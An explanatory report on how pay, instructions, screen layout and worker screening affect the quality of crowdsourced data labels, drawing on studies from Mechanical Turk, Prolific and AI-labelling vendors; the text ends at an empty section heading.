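# How Pay, Incentives and Task Design Affect the Quality of Crowdsourced Labels

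## How paid labelling works and how its quality is measured

Crowdsourced labelling means paying many people, mostly strangers hired online, to record judgments about data. A label is one worker's judgment on one item, such as the category of a photograph, a score for how angry a headline sounds, or a choice of the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use these labels to train and test AI systems, so a bad label can distort both what a system learns and the score people judge it by. Label quality depends partly on the workers and partly on the buyer's choices about pay, instructions and task layout.

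A requester is the person or organisation that posts the work and pays for it. A crowdworker does short paid tasks through an online platform and is usually unknown to the requester. A vendor is a company that recruits, manages and pays labellers for a client such as an AI laboratory.

### A job on an open platform

For two decades the best-known marketplace was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 registered workers. Some depended on it for their income, including Kauffman (2026), who describes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* relying on it as a full-time job after an illness forced her to work from home.

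The requester divided each job into small self-contained tasks, wrote the instructions, and set a reward per task, a time limit and the number of different workers who should answer each task. The requester could also admit only workers who had passed a test, or whose past work other requesters had accepted often enough. Workers picked tasks from a list, did as many or as few as they liked, and submitted their answers. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject each submission. According to Amazon's *FAQs*, Amazon took no part in that decision, and a worker who thought a rejection unfair could only write to the requester. Workers whose submissions were approved received the base pay, which is the amount paid for accepted work regardless of its accuracy. The requester could add a bonus at will.

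A worker whose submission was rejected lost the reward and also got a lower approval rating, the share of past work that requesters had accepted, which other requesters used as a filter. Sometimes the requester was at fault. CloudResearch's *New safety feature* describes researchers who set up a study wrongly and so rejected many workers' submissions automatically. *Approving and rejecting work*, a guide for requesters from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advised them to reject only work that showed no effort, and never to punish a worker for misreading unclear instructions. Following this advice is fair to workers, but it makes the rating a weaker measure of skill, because a high rating then mostly means that no requester has caught the worker making no effort.

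Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026 and, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed the marketplace permanently on 30 September. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, two services through which firms ordered labels and human reviews. Many of the experiments on pay and task design used workers from Mechanical Turk, who chose tasks worth a few cents from a list. The results may not apply to the contractors who now do much of the labelling for AI laboratories.

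### A job run by a vendor

TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the competitors that grew as Mechanical Turk declined. Prolific is the most similar to Mechanical Turk, as it is a marketplace where researchers post studies to a pool of registered participants. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that AI laboratories now tend to use vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply vetted experts. Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch report, puts gross annualised revenue at $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at that valuation.

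Labellers who work through a vendor apply to the company rather than to individual tasks. According to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an AI avatar usually interviews applicants by video and scores the interview. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. The vendor then places contractors on a client's project, where they may write difficult prompts, correct a model's reasoning or grade its answers. Pay is often hourly, but one contractor, whom bianet calls Victoria, said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she and her colleagues were paid nothing for tasks that ran over.

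The difference between open platforms and vendors that matters most for quality is who controls the work. On an open platform, one requester writes the instructions, sets the reward and judges the work. With a vendor, the client specifies the job but usually leaves the vendor to choose the workers and set their pay, so a client who suspects that the pay is too low or the time limit too tight has to negotiate a change with another company.

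### Four ways to measure quality

**Gold questions.** A gold question is an item whose answer the requester already knows, mixed in with the others to check the worker. AWS's *Assignment Review Policies* describes Mechanical Turk settings with which a requester could attach an answer key and have the system approve or reject submissions by their score on it. One weakness is that a small set of gold questions can misjudge workers. If a requester drops anyone who gets fewer than seven of ten right, a worker who is right 80% of the time will be dropped about 12% of the time, and a worker who is right only 60% of the time will be kept about 38% of the time. Gold questions also tend to be clear cases, because the requester has to be sure of the answers, and a worker who learns to spot them can be careful on those alone.

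**Agreement between workers** needs no answer key. The simplest figure is the share of items on which two workers give the same label, but that share can be high by chance. If two workers each call 90% of comments harmless and pick which ones at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for two workers, takes this out:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

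Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If these two workers agree on 85% of comments, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, which is poor. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that works with any number of workers and with missing labels. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that kappa can be low even when workers agree on nearly everything, if one category dominates, and that the usual verbal grades ("moderate", "substantial") have no universally accepted cut-offs. Low agreement may result from vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task, and the figure alone cannot show which. High agreement shows only that workers give the same answers, which may be wrong.

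**Agreement with experts** comes closer to what most requesters want to know. Measuring it is expensive, so requesters usually check a sample. It also treats the expert's label as correct, though experts make mistakes and disagree with one another.

**Time spent** on a task costs nothing to record. Very short times can indicate that a worker is clicking without reading. Otherwise, time is a weak measure of quality, because a fast worker may be practised and a slow one may have left the page open. Where a vendor caps the time per task, the recorded times partly reflect the cap.

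Gold questions and both kinds of agreement are worse measures of quality when the label is a preference comparison, a judgment of which of two or more model answers to the same prompt is better. A requester can write gold questions only for pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, and those pairs need the least judgment. An expert can settle whether an answer contains a factual error, but on tone or length the expert has only a personal preference, like anyone else. Differences in taste also limit agreement, however careful the workers are. If 70% of attentive people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, two honest workers drawn at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A requester who pushes agreement above that has taught workers to guess the common answer. James makes the related point that disagreement is not merely noise, and that recording who gave each label can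 preserve real differences that a single combined label would erase. Time spent is as good or bad a measure here as it is for other labels, which is one reason requesters may be tempted to rely on it.

### Combining several workers' labels

The oldest remedy for unreliable workers is to ask several and take the majority. Suppose three workers answer a question with two possible answers, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the one who errs, each with probability p²(1 − p). So the majority is right with probability

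p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When three workers independently label an item with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784 at p = 0.70 and 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896 at p = 0.80. Voting does not improve accuracy when workers guess, and it lowers accuracy when they are wrong more often than right. At p = 0.40, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

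A requester can get the accuracy of a three-worker majority vote with fewer labels. In an example from AWS's *Review Policy Use Cases*, two workers categorise a product and the system calls in a third only if they disagree. Accuracy is identical because two matching votes out of three decide the result, and at p = 0.70 the average number of labels per item falls from 3 to 2.42. Voting is still an expensive way to improve accuracy, since two or three labels from workers at 0.70 are less accurate together than one label from a worker at 0.80. If better instructions or screening can raise workers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, they beat the vote and cost far less on a large job.

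The formula fails when workers make the same errors. Suppose workers are right 70% of the time overall, but something, such as a misleading example in the instructions, makes all of them mislabel a fifth of the items. On the rest, each worker is right 87.5% of the time. Three votes then give 76.6% accuracy instead of 78.4%. Eleven independent workers would reach 92%, but with these shared errors accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many workers vote. Agreement makes the problem harder to detect, because workers all give the same wrong label on the affected items.

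Language models are a newer source of shared errors. TechRadar cites a 2023 study in which researchers in Switzerland estimated that 46% of workers used AI systems on their tasks. If three workers paste the same question into the same model, the requester pays for three labels but gets little more information than one would provide.

### The 2008 test against experts

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) did the most to make cheap labels respectable in language research. Snow and colleagues took five tasks that already had expert labels, posted them on Mechanical Turk and collected ten labels for every item, paying $25.82 for 21,690 labels in total.

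| Task | Labels | Ten workers combined | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in headlines | 7,000 | correlation with experts 0.694 | one expert: 0.603 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 300 | correlation 0.952 | an earlier study: 0.958 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | 89.7% correct | experts agree 91–96% of the time |
| Say which of two events came first | 4,620 | 94% correct | no expert figure |
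| Pick the meaning of "president" | 1,770 | 99.4% correct | best software: 98% |

A single worker was clearly worse than a single expert. On the headline task, one worker's ratings correlated 0.433 with the experts' (1 means the two rise and fall in perfect step, 0 that they are unrelated). Averaging the ratings of four workers was typically enough to match one expert, though for fear even ten workers fell slightly short. In the "president" task, the workers' majority differed from the expert answer only once, by nine votes to one. The expert answer was wrong in that case, because it labelled the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

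Snow and colleagues also weighted votes by each worker's reliability, which they estimated from items with known answers. In the simplest version, a worker of accuracy p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so one worker at 0.80 counts as much as about 3.4 workers at 0.60, and a pure guesser gets no weight. A fuller version, which also allowed for each worker's bias towards "yes" or "no", raised accuracy by an average of 4.0% on the sentence task and 3.4% on the event task. This version also assumed that workers err independently.

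The result is solid within the study's narrow scope. Snow and colleagues picked tasks that they expected untrained people to find natural, and allowed only multiple-choice answers or numbers within a fixed range. They did not vary the pay. The study provides no evidence about long or specialised work, or about comparisons between two essays where no expert key exists. They also noticed that a few workers often do a large part of a job, so one person's habits can affect much of a dataset.

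### Why labels go wrong

A worker may give a bad label because they do not know what the requester wants, cannot do the task, or are not trying. A gold score of 60% could result from any of these. Clearer instructions and worked examples help someone who has misunderstood. Someone who lacks the knowledge needs training, or the task needs a different worker. Money, supervision and a sense that the work matters act mainly on effort, so a bonus will not correct a worker's misreading of the question. All three can improve a worker's labels only if the task is effort-responsive, meaning that a worker who tries harder produces better work.

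The pattern of errors gives some clues about their cause. Workers who misunderstand the task tend to make consistent mistakes. They agree with each other but not with the answer key, or they split into two groups that interpret the task differently. Workers who lack skill mostly get the hard items wrong, while those who aren't trying also get easy items wrong, often quickly. The clues are much weaker in preference comparisons, because someone who clicks at random and someone with careful but unusual tastes can have much the same agreement figures.

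## Writing the instructions and designing the labelling screen

Workers on an open platform often know nothing about a job beyond its instructions, not even what project the labels are for. A misleading sentence therefore reaches every worker and produces shared errors that a majority vote cannot remove. On Mechanical Turk, the instructions also served as an informal contract, because requesters used them to decide whose work to reject.

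### Deciding what to ask

The requester first has to choose the question and the answer options. Beck (2025) writes in the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality* that more options give the requester more information but make each judgment harder. A "don't know" option spares workers from picking a label they think is wrong, but some will use it whenever they are slightly unsure, and Beck found no clear evidence on whether it helps overall. An "other" option is easier to justify when the requester cannot list every category in advance.

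Opinion questions have a further problem because a random click looks like a real opinion. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, asked workers to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles. They then repeated the job with added questions that had checkable answers, such as how many images an article contained, which workers could not count without opening the article. Far fewer workers gave junk answers the second time, and the ratings came closer to those of experienced Wikipedia editors. The comparison does not show whether the added questions made careless workers more careful or drove them to other tasks, but either effect helps the requester.

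### Wording the rule

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested the wording of instructions using the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard, because someone has to decide what counts as excessive.

They recruited 307 workers on Prolific and showed each of them the same 100 photographs of building entrances, one at a time and in random order. Workers had to label each entrance as barrier-free or not for a person in a wheelchair. They had no time limit, and the instructions stayed on the screen. Laux and colleagues assigned each worker at random to one of three versions:

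- The standard said that entrances "must be accessible for wheelchair users without help by another person".
- The incomplete rules ruled out steps, allowed a small doorstep where it was technically necessary, and asked for ramps that were safe and easy to use.
- The full rules set the doorstep limit at 2 cm, told workers to judge by eye whether they saw a stair or a mere doorstep, and required a handrail on every ramp.

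Within each version, some workers could also earn a £3 accuracy bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

| Instructions | Accuracy | Photos workers had trouble with | Workers who said the instructions "helped a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 18 | 43% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 16 | 40% |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 14 | 56% |

Of the six groups, the one given the full rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7% (the abstract gives 87.5%). The other five figures are rough estimates from the published averages and assume groups of equal size. Full rules without the bonus gave about 84.5%. The incomplete rules gave about 78% with the bonus and 76% without it, and the standard gave about 76% with the bonus and 74% without it.

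Full rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over the standard, while the bonus raised it by about 2 (80.1% against 78.2% across all versions). The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for workers who had the full rules, as one would expect if the other workers' main problem was not knowing what the requester wanted. After controlling for other factors, Laux and colleagues found that the full rules raised accuracy 3.7 times as much as a university education did and 6.3 times as much as earlier labelling experience.

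One worker with the full rules was also slightly more accurate than a majority vote of three workers with the standard would have been, since three independent workers who are each right 74.9% of the time reach 84.3% by majority.

Workers took 2.95 seconds per photo with the full rules and 2.56 with the standard. The bonus slowed them more, from 2.47 seconds to 3.14, and workers with both the full rules and the bonus took 3.4. At $5 an hour, Laux and colleagues estimated that labelling 1,000 photos would cost about $3.50 with the standard, $4 with the full rules and $7.10 with the rules and bonus. Without a bonus, the rules added roughly 105 correct labels for 50 cents, and adding the bonus then produced about 22 more for $3. The estimate leaves out the cost of writing the rules, which a requester pays only once. It also treats the bonus as a 50% rise in pay, but the paper is inconsistent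 about base pay, giving it as £6 an hour in some places, £6 for the whole study in another and £4.50 in a third. The job took 4.68 minutes on average, so at £6 an hour a worker earned about 47p, and a £3 bonus was more than six times that. The rules were the cheaper improvement on any of these readings, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

A bigger difficulty is that one of the researchers made the answer key using the full rules, so the workers who had those rules also had the criteria used to mark their answers. Almost all of the advantage came from entrances labelled not barrier-free in the key. Workers labelled 76% of these correctly with the full rules and only 60% with the standard, whereas accuracy on barrier-free entrances ranged only from 86% to 95% across the six groups. In the key, a step-free ramp without a handrail counted as not barrier-free, which a worker with the standard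 could not have known. Some of the 11 points therefore came from workers learning the requester's definition rather than getting better at spotting barriers.

Laux and colleagues reply that workers with the full rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that personal interpretations of accessibility are unwelcome. This is a good answer for a requester who has already settled on a definition, and such a requester should print it in the instructions. The answer is weaker where the definition is in dispute. An answer key made by wheelchair users, without reference to the rules, would have shown whether the rules made the labels more accurate or only more uniform. The study also cannot show which detail changed the results, because workers received the 2 cm limit, the advice on judging by eye and the handrail requirement together.

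### Choosing examples and keeping the text short

*Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) tested seven common pieces of advice for requesters: use bullet points, define each input, state the format, name the tools to use, give examples, explain what leads to rejection, and make sure each question can be answered whatever the answers to the others. Wu and Quinn wrote eight versions of one Mechanical Turk task, in which workers had to extract information from a picture and enter it in a set form. One version broke all seven guidelines, and each of the others followed only one. Fifteen workers did each version.

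Naming the tool raised accuracy by 30 percentage points over the version that ignored all the advice, and giving examples raised it by 20. Neither gain was statistically significant, because with so few workers only a difference of more than 32 points would have been. Both versions were significantly more accurate than the one that followed only the advice on independent questions. Both changes helped because many workers entered a full web address instead of a shortened one, and the tool and the examples dealt with that step. Examples seem most useful when they show what workers get wrong, so a requester should choose them after seeing some mistakes.

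The version that explained the grounds for rejection was 199 words long, while the others averaged about 91, and the share of workers who took the task after viewing it fell by 45 percentage points. Wu and Quinn attribute the drop to length, but a paragraph about losing one's pay might also put people off. Only one version was long, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The full rules in the wheelchair study were also longer than the standard ones, but only by a few lines.

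Wu and Quinn conclude that workers cope with flawed instructions better than most requesters believe, but their experiment is too small to support this. It could detect only differences above 32 points, so it would have missed the 11-point gain that Laux and colleagues found.

Wu and Quinn also surveyed 135 real tasks, each from a different requester. Workers looked at screenshots and rated the vocabulary, the data requirements and the order of the text an average of 4.1 out of 5. Wu and Quinn also describe a larger study by Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in which workers rated 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks as moderately clear on average, with no steady improvement over a year. Both results may overstate how well requesters in general write instructions. Wu and Quinn suspect that people who wrote bad instructions got bad data and left the platform. Workers looking at screenshots may also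 miss problems that appear only when doing the task.

Gadiraju and colleagues split clarity into two parts, the goal (what the requester needs) and the role (the steps the worker should take). This distinction is useful when revising instructions. The wheelchair standard has a clear goal but no steps, and the clear goal may be why 43% of the workers who used it still said it had helped a lot.

### Laying out the screen

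Finnerty and colleagues (2013), in *Keep It Simple*, found that workers did better with a plain screen than with a complicated one. Keeping the screen plain is sensible, but it doesn't settle the more awkward choice of how to arrange two questions about the same item.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested five screen layouts for labelling hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. They recruited 917 workers in the United States through Prolific and assigned each at random to one layout. Every worker read the same definitions and saw example tweets containing hate speech, offensive language, both and neither. Each worker labelled up to 50 tweets, and three workers labelled each tweet under each layout.

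| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

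Although the tweets and definitions were identical, workers using the fourth layout labelled tweets as hate speech a quarter more often than workers using the single screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels of both kinds. On the single screen, a worker can tick "neither" once and move on, whereas the other layouts require a separate decision on each question.

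Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, a language model often adapted to classify text, on the labels from each layout. They scored each model against labels pooled from all five layouts, using balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on tweets that have the label and on tweets that don't. The single screen gave the worst model for offensive language, at 0.772 against 0.792 to 0.802 for the rest. For hate speech, the scores ran from 0.681 to 0.704, and the single screen fell in the middle. These gaps are small, but the models differed more in which tweets they flagged. On offensive language, the four models trained on split layouts agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75).

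The majority labels also differed between layouts, with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Layout can't explain all of that difference, because two groups of three workers would disagree on some tweets even with identical screens. Kern and colleagues did not run any layout twice to measure how often this happens.

An earlier experiment shows that little of this carries over from one job to the next. Kern and colleagues report that in 2022 Beck and others tested the same two questions on a single screen and on separate screens in both orders. Workers called 40.0% of tweets offensive on the single screen and about 34% to 35% on split screens, the reverse of the later result. In both experiments, however, workers found more hate speech when they answered the hate speech question first. In 2022 the difference was large, 46.6% against 39.3%.

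Nobody can tell which layout gives the right percentage, because hate speech has no agreed correct labels to check against. A requester can choose one layout, keep it for the whole job and record it with the data. Changing the layout partway through can make hate speech appear to rise or fall when only the layout has changed.

Effort also matters in newer screens that show a label suggested by an AI system for the worker to confirm or correct. According to the summary of *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) in Beck's thesis, workers were less likely to correct a suggestion when they had to supply the right value than when they could just flag the error. People who were more sceptical of AI judged the suggestions more accurately. Requiring a correction gives the requester more information about each error found, but more errors get through. One possible compromise is to let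 workers flag errors with a single click and pay for the corrections as a separate task.

### Choosing how many items to show, and in what order

Putting several items on one page saves clicks and loading time, but workers then compare each item with those around it. Beck reports that workers rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. This can also happen with one item per screen. A page of ten probably makes it worse, though none of these experiments varied the number of items on a page. When workers need to check the rules for each item, as with the wheelchair entrances, showing one item per screen with the rules beside it is safer.

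Workers' labels can also change over a long session. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, workers who went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, applied a label less often when it came second. The rate for offensive language was 59.0% when it came first and 54.4% when it came second, and the rates for hate speech were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made the second batch worse. Beck describes a related study in which workers became slightly less likely to flag tweets as the task went on.

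Beck recommends showing items in a random order, different for each worker, so that these effects do not fall on the same items every time. This conflicts with active learning, in which the model being trained picks the items it would learn most from and sends those to workers first. Active learning can cut the number of labels needed, so a requester has to weigh that saving against the bias from a fixed order.

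### Testing the instructions in a pilot

A small trial run will expose most bad instructions before they do much damage. Suppose a requester starts with this rule for the photographs of entrances:

*Before: An entrance is barrier-free if a wheelchair user can get in without help.*

The requester asks five workers to label 60 photos. At three seconds a label, that is 15 minutes of paid work in total. The five disagree on 14 photos. If they were merely careless, the 14 would be a random mixture. Instead, 13 of them show a low doorstep or a ramp, although only 20 of the 60 photos do. Three workers also write to ask whether a ramp without a rail counts, and one asks what to do when a parked car hides the door. Both the questions and the disagreements point to gaps in the rule, so the requester rewrites it:

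*After: Choose "barrier-free" only if the way in has no step. Ignore a doorstep lower than 2 cm, judging by eye. A ramp counts only if it has a handrail. If you cannot see the ground in front of the door, choose "can't tell".*

When pilot workers disagree on a label but nobody writes to the requester about it, the requester can ask them for a sentence explaining each choice. Beck recommends collecting these reasons before the main job, while the numbers are small enough to make it affordable. The second trial needs new workers and new photos, since the first group has already learned what the requester cares about.

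A pilot will not reveal a rule that is clear but wrong. If five workers apply the handrail clause perfectly, they will agree on every ramp, even those a wheelchair user could easily manage without a rail. Before the main job, the requester should ask someone who knows the subject to check some of the photos that all the workers labelled the same way. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) argue in *Better pay, clearer guidance* that tests of instruction design should also inform any future standards for labelling.

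If workers still disagree about what counts as hate speech after two or three revisions of the instructions, they may really hold different opinions, as with preference comparisons. At that point the requester should stop adding clauses.

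## Choosing workers by tests, track records and attention checks

Clear instructions do little for workers who don't read them or lack the skill to follow them. A requester on an open platform can use three filters to keep such workers out:

- A track-record threshold admits only workers with a high enough approval rating and number of accepted tasks. It favours people who have avoided rejection on other jobs and have spent a long time on the platform.
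- A qualification test is a test that a worker must pass before starting the paid work. It favours people who can do this particular task, at least on the day of the test.
- An attention check is an item that shows only whether the worker is reading, such as an instruction to pick a given option. It catches people who click without looking, but says nothing about skill.

### How much an approval rating shows

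The best-known case for approval ratings comes from two experiments on Mechanical Turk, published in 2014. In the first, the researchers gave a personality survey to 458 workers with ratings above 95% and 236 with lower ratings. Some surveys included attention checks, one of which asked whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television. Of the highly rated workers, 2.6% failed at least one check, compared with 33.9% of the others. The low-rated workers also gave less consistent answers to questions that measured the same trait. The researchers concluded that a high rating was enough to ensure good data without attention checks.

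The second experiment used new checks that workers could not have seen before. All 537 workers had ratings of at least 95%, yet 20% of those with more than 500 accepted tasks failed at least one check, as did 29% of those with fewer than 100. The new checks were harder, so these failure rates are not directly comparable with those in the first experiment, but some workers may have passed the earlier checks from memory.

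The researchers also looked for workers rated below 90% and found only 30 in ten days. They thought it more likely that the platform had driven bad workers out than that requesters were approving almost everything, but later evidence favours the second explanation. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that universities usually expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, so a bot or an inattentive person can keep a high rating. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2023) cite observations in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that the 95% threshold no longer worked after a surge of bots in 2018.

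A stricter approval-rating threshold selects better workers. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) recruited about 15 workers for each of 15 combinations of approval rating and number of accepted tasks. The workers marked every mention of two people or things in a 244-word document and rated the sentiment of ten short texts, both tasks with known answers. Workers rated below 99% did consistently badly on both tasks, and fewer than a quarter of them did well at marking mentions. Among workers rated 99% or more, those with more accepted tasks were better at marking mentions. On the sentiment task, the workers with the fewest and the most accepted tasks both beat those in between, but this may be chance, since one worker shifts a group's score by about seven points.

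Even an approval rating of 99% does not ensure good labels on a hard task. In *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022), 276 workers with ratings of at least 99% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks scored how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.080. It still makes sense to exclude workers with low ratings, but a high rating is only weak evidence that a worker's labels will be reliable.

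### Comparing platforms

Platforms also vet workers themselves, and the choice of platform can affect quality more than a requester's rating filter does. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to about 500 people from each of five sources. Where the source allowed it, they required a 95% rating and 100 past surveys. They counted respondents as high quality only if they failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, left no nonsensical comment, had a unique worker ID, IP address and location, and did not describe their own data as poor.

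| Source | High-quality respondents | Cost of each one | Recalled which video they had watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 26.4% | $4.36 | 52.2% |
| CloudResearch's Mechanical Turk Toolkit | 62.0% | $2.00 | 81.8% |
| Prolific | 67.9% | $1.90 | 83.5% |
| Qualtrics, which recruits through other panels | 53.2% | $8.17 | 75.0% |
| Psychology students | 52.8% | course credit | 73.0% |

The first column exaggerates Mechanical Turk's problems. Only 53% of its respondents had a unique location, and CloudResearch's filters block duplicate addresses and suspicious locations, so they remove people who would have failed the quality measure anyway. But that measure did not include recalling the video, and the gap in recall is still 30 points. CloudResearch recruited from the same marketplace with the same rating threshold, so its extra filters must have caught many bad respondents whom the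 rating had missed.

Douglas and colleagues had no funding from any of the platforms, which matters because the companies have disputed each other's results. *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) compared Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch, Prolific and two panels in two studies with about 4,000 people. The sites differed most in participants' comprehension, attention and dishonesty. Three of the five researchers worked for Prolific, and an early version suggested that using other platforms might be a misuse of research budgets. A rebuttal, *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021), pointed out these ties. According to Douglas and colleagues, CloudResearch's team also found that many of its quality filters had been off during the comparison, and the Prolific team then added a study with the filters on. An erratum to the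 paper later corrected some figures on dishonesty, but participants from Mechanical Turk were still more dishonest than those from Prolific and CloudResearch. In Douglas and colleagues' independent test, Prolific and CloudResearch had fairly similar results.

These rankings go out of date quickly. Cohen and colleagues report that a blogger's recommendation in July 2021 brought many young women to Prolific and distorted its pool, and that CloudResearch has begun replacing its Toolkit with Connect, which has its own participants. All of these comparisons used surveys, so they measure attention and honesty much more than the ability to label difficult data.

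### What attention checks miss

Some attention checks are so easy that nearly everyone passes. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, 98% of Mechanical Turk respondents could multiply three by four and 94% picked "strongly agree" when told to, but only about half could say which of three videos they had just watched. A question about the item's content is therefore a better check than a trick instruction and harder to pass from habit, though a worker who pastes everything into a chatbot may pass either.

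Attention checks can also reject good workers. Douglas and colleagues cite a study that asked participants to respond to the statement "All my friends are aliens". Some answered thoughtfully that everyone is an alien to someone, which was probably not what the researchers were looking for. Requesters should try their checks on a few people first and avoid dropping anyone over a single failure.

Checks at the start of a job seem worth having. According to a summary of *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples*, two simple checks at the start of a survey substantially improved the answers without making the sample less like the general population.

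### Setting the pass mark

A qualification test should stop guessers without turning away good workers who slip once or twice. Suppose the test has ten questions with two possible answers each, and the pass mark is eight. A guesser can produce 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 45 have eight right, 10 have nine right and one has all ten right, so the guesser passes 56 times in 1,024, or 5.5% of the time. In general, a worker who is right with probability p gets at least k of n questions right with probability

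Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i questions are right. For a worker of 90% accuracy and a pass mark of eight out of ten, the three terms are 19.4%, 38.7% and 34.9%, which add up to 93%.

| Pass mark | Guesser (50%) | 60% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 34% | 74% | 92% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 17% | 68% | 93% |
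| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 5% | 63% | 96% |

All three tests require 80% correct, but the five-question test passes more than three times as many guessers as the ten-question one. If 30% of applicants guess and the rest are 90% accurate, guessers make up 8% of those who pass the shorter test and 2.5% of those who pass the longer one. With three tries, a guesser passes the five-question test 46% of the time and the ten-question test 16% of the time, so a requester should allow one try or change the questions.

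Adding answer options takes less of the workers' time than adding questions. With five options per question, a worker who guesses at random gets at least eight of ten right about once in 13,000 attempts.

### A screening pipeline from start to finish

Zhang and colleagues built a pipeline to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries of articles. They started with 200 workers in the United States, in four rounds of 50. All had ratings of at least 99% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks.

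Workers first read definitions and examples of six qualities, such as whether a summary is grammatical and whether everything in it appears in the article. They had to restate the instructions in their own words. They then judged three summaries yes or no on each quality, and Zhang and colleagues compared these judgments with their own. An attention check in the last summary eliminated 62 workers. Of the rest, 8 made no mistakes and 18 made one, and these 26 went on to the next stage.

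The pass mark was strict. If all 18 judgments counted and workers could make only one mistake in total, someone who was right 90% of the time would have had a 45% chance of passing. Zhang and colleagues may have turned away many capable people.

The second stage tested endurance. Workers spent about an hour rating four summaries of each of ten articles, from 1 to 10, for how well they captured the important information. Of the 26 workers, 19 accepted and 12 finished. Their alpha was low, at 0.396, but the scale had ten points and this quality was the most subjective of the six.

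In the final task, the comparison of summaries on which other workers had reached an alpha of 0.080, all 12 accepted and 8 finished within a week. Those eight reached 0.534. Cleaning up the unscreened workers' data afterwards was less effective:

- Dropping those who worked faster than people normally read, or who did fewer than three tasks, left agreement almost unchanged.
- Taking the median score of groups of five workers raised alpha to 0.188.
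- A statistical method that estimates each worker's competence raised it to 0.380, but kept only 19% of the workers. Stricter settings raised it further and left some items with no labels.

Eight workers recruited through CloudResearch reached 0.513, so a requester could have got nearly the same agreement without building a pipeline.

Zhang and colleagues put the total cost at $514, or $42.80 for each of the 12 workers. This assumes full pay for everyone who qualified for the endurance stage, so the actual cost was probably lower.

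Screening found workers who agreed with one another, but Zhang and colleagues concede that it did not guarantee correct answers. On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the experts' scores, though the margin of error (−0.61 to 0.65) is too wide to show how closely the two groups agreed. Scores from GPT-4, then a leading language model, had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores (0.41 to 0.96). A requester who copies the screening process should compare the chosen workers with experts on the real task before ordering thousands of labels.

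### Selecting people or changing the process

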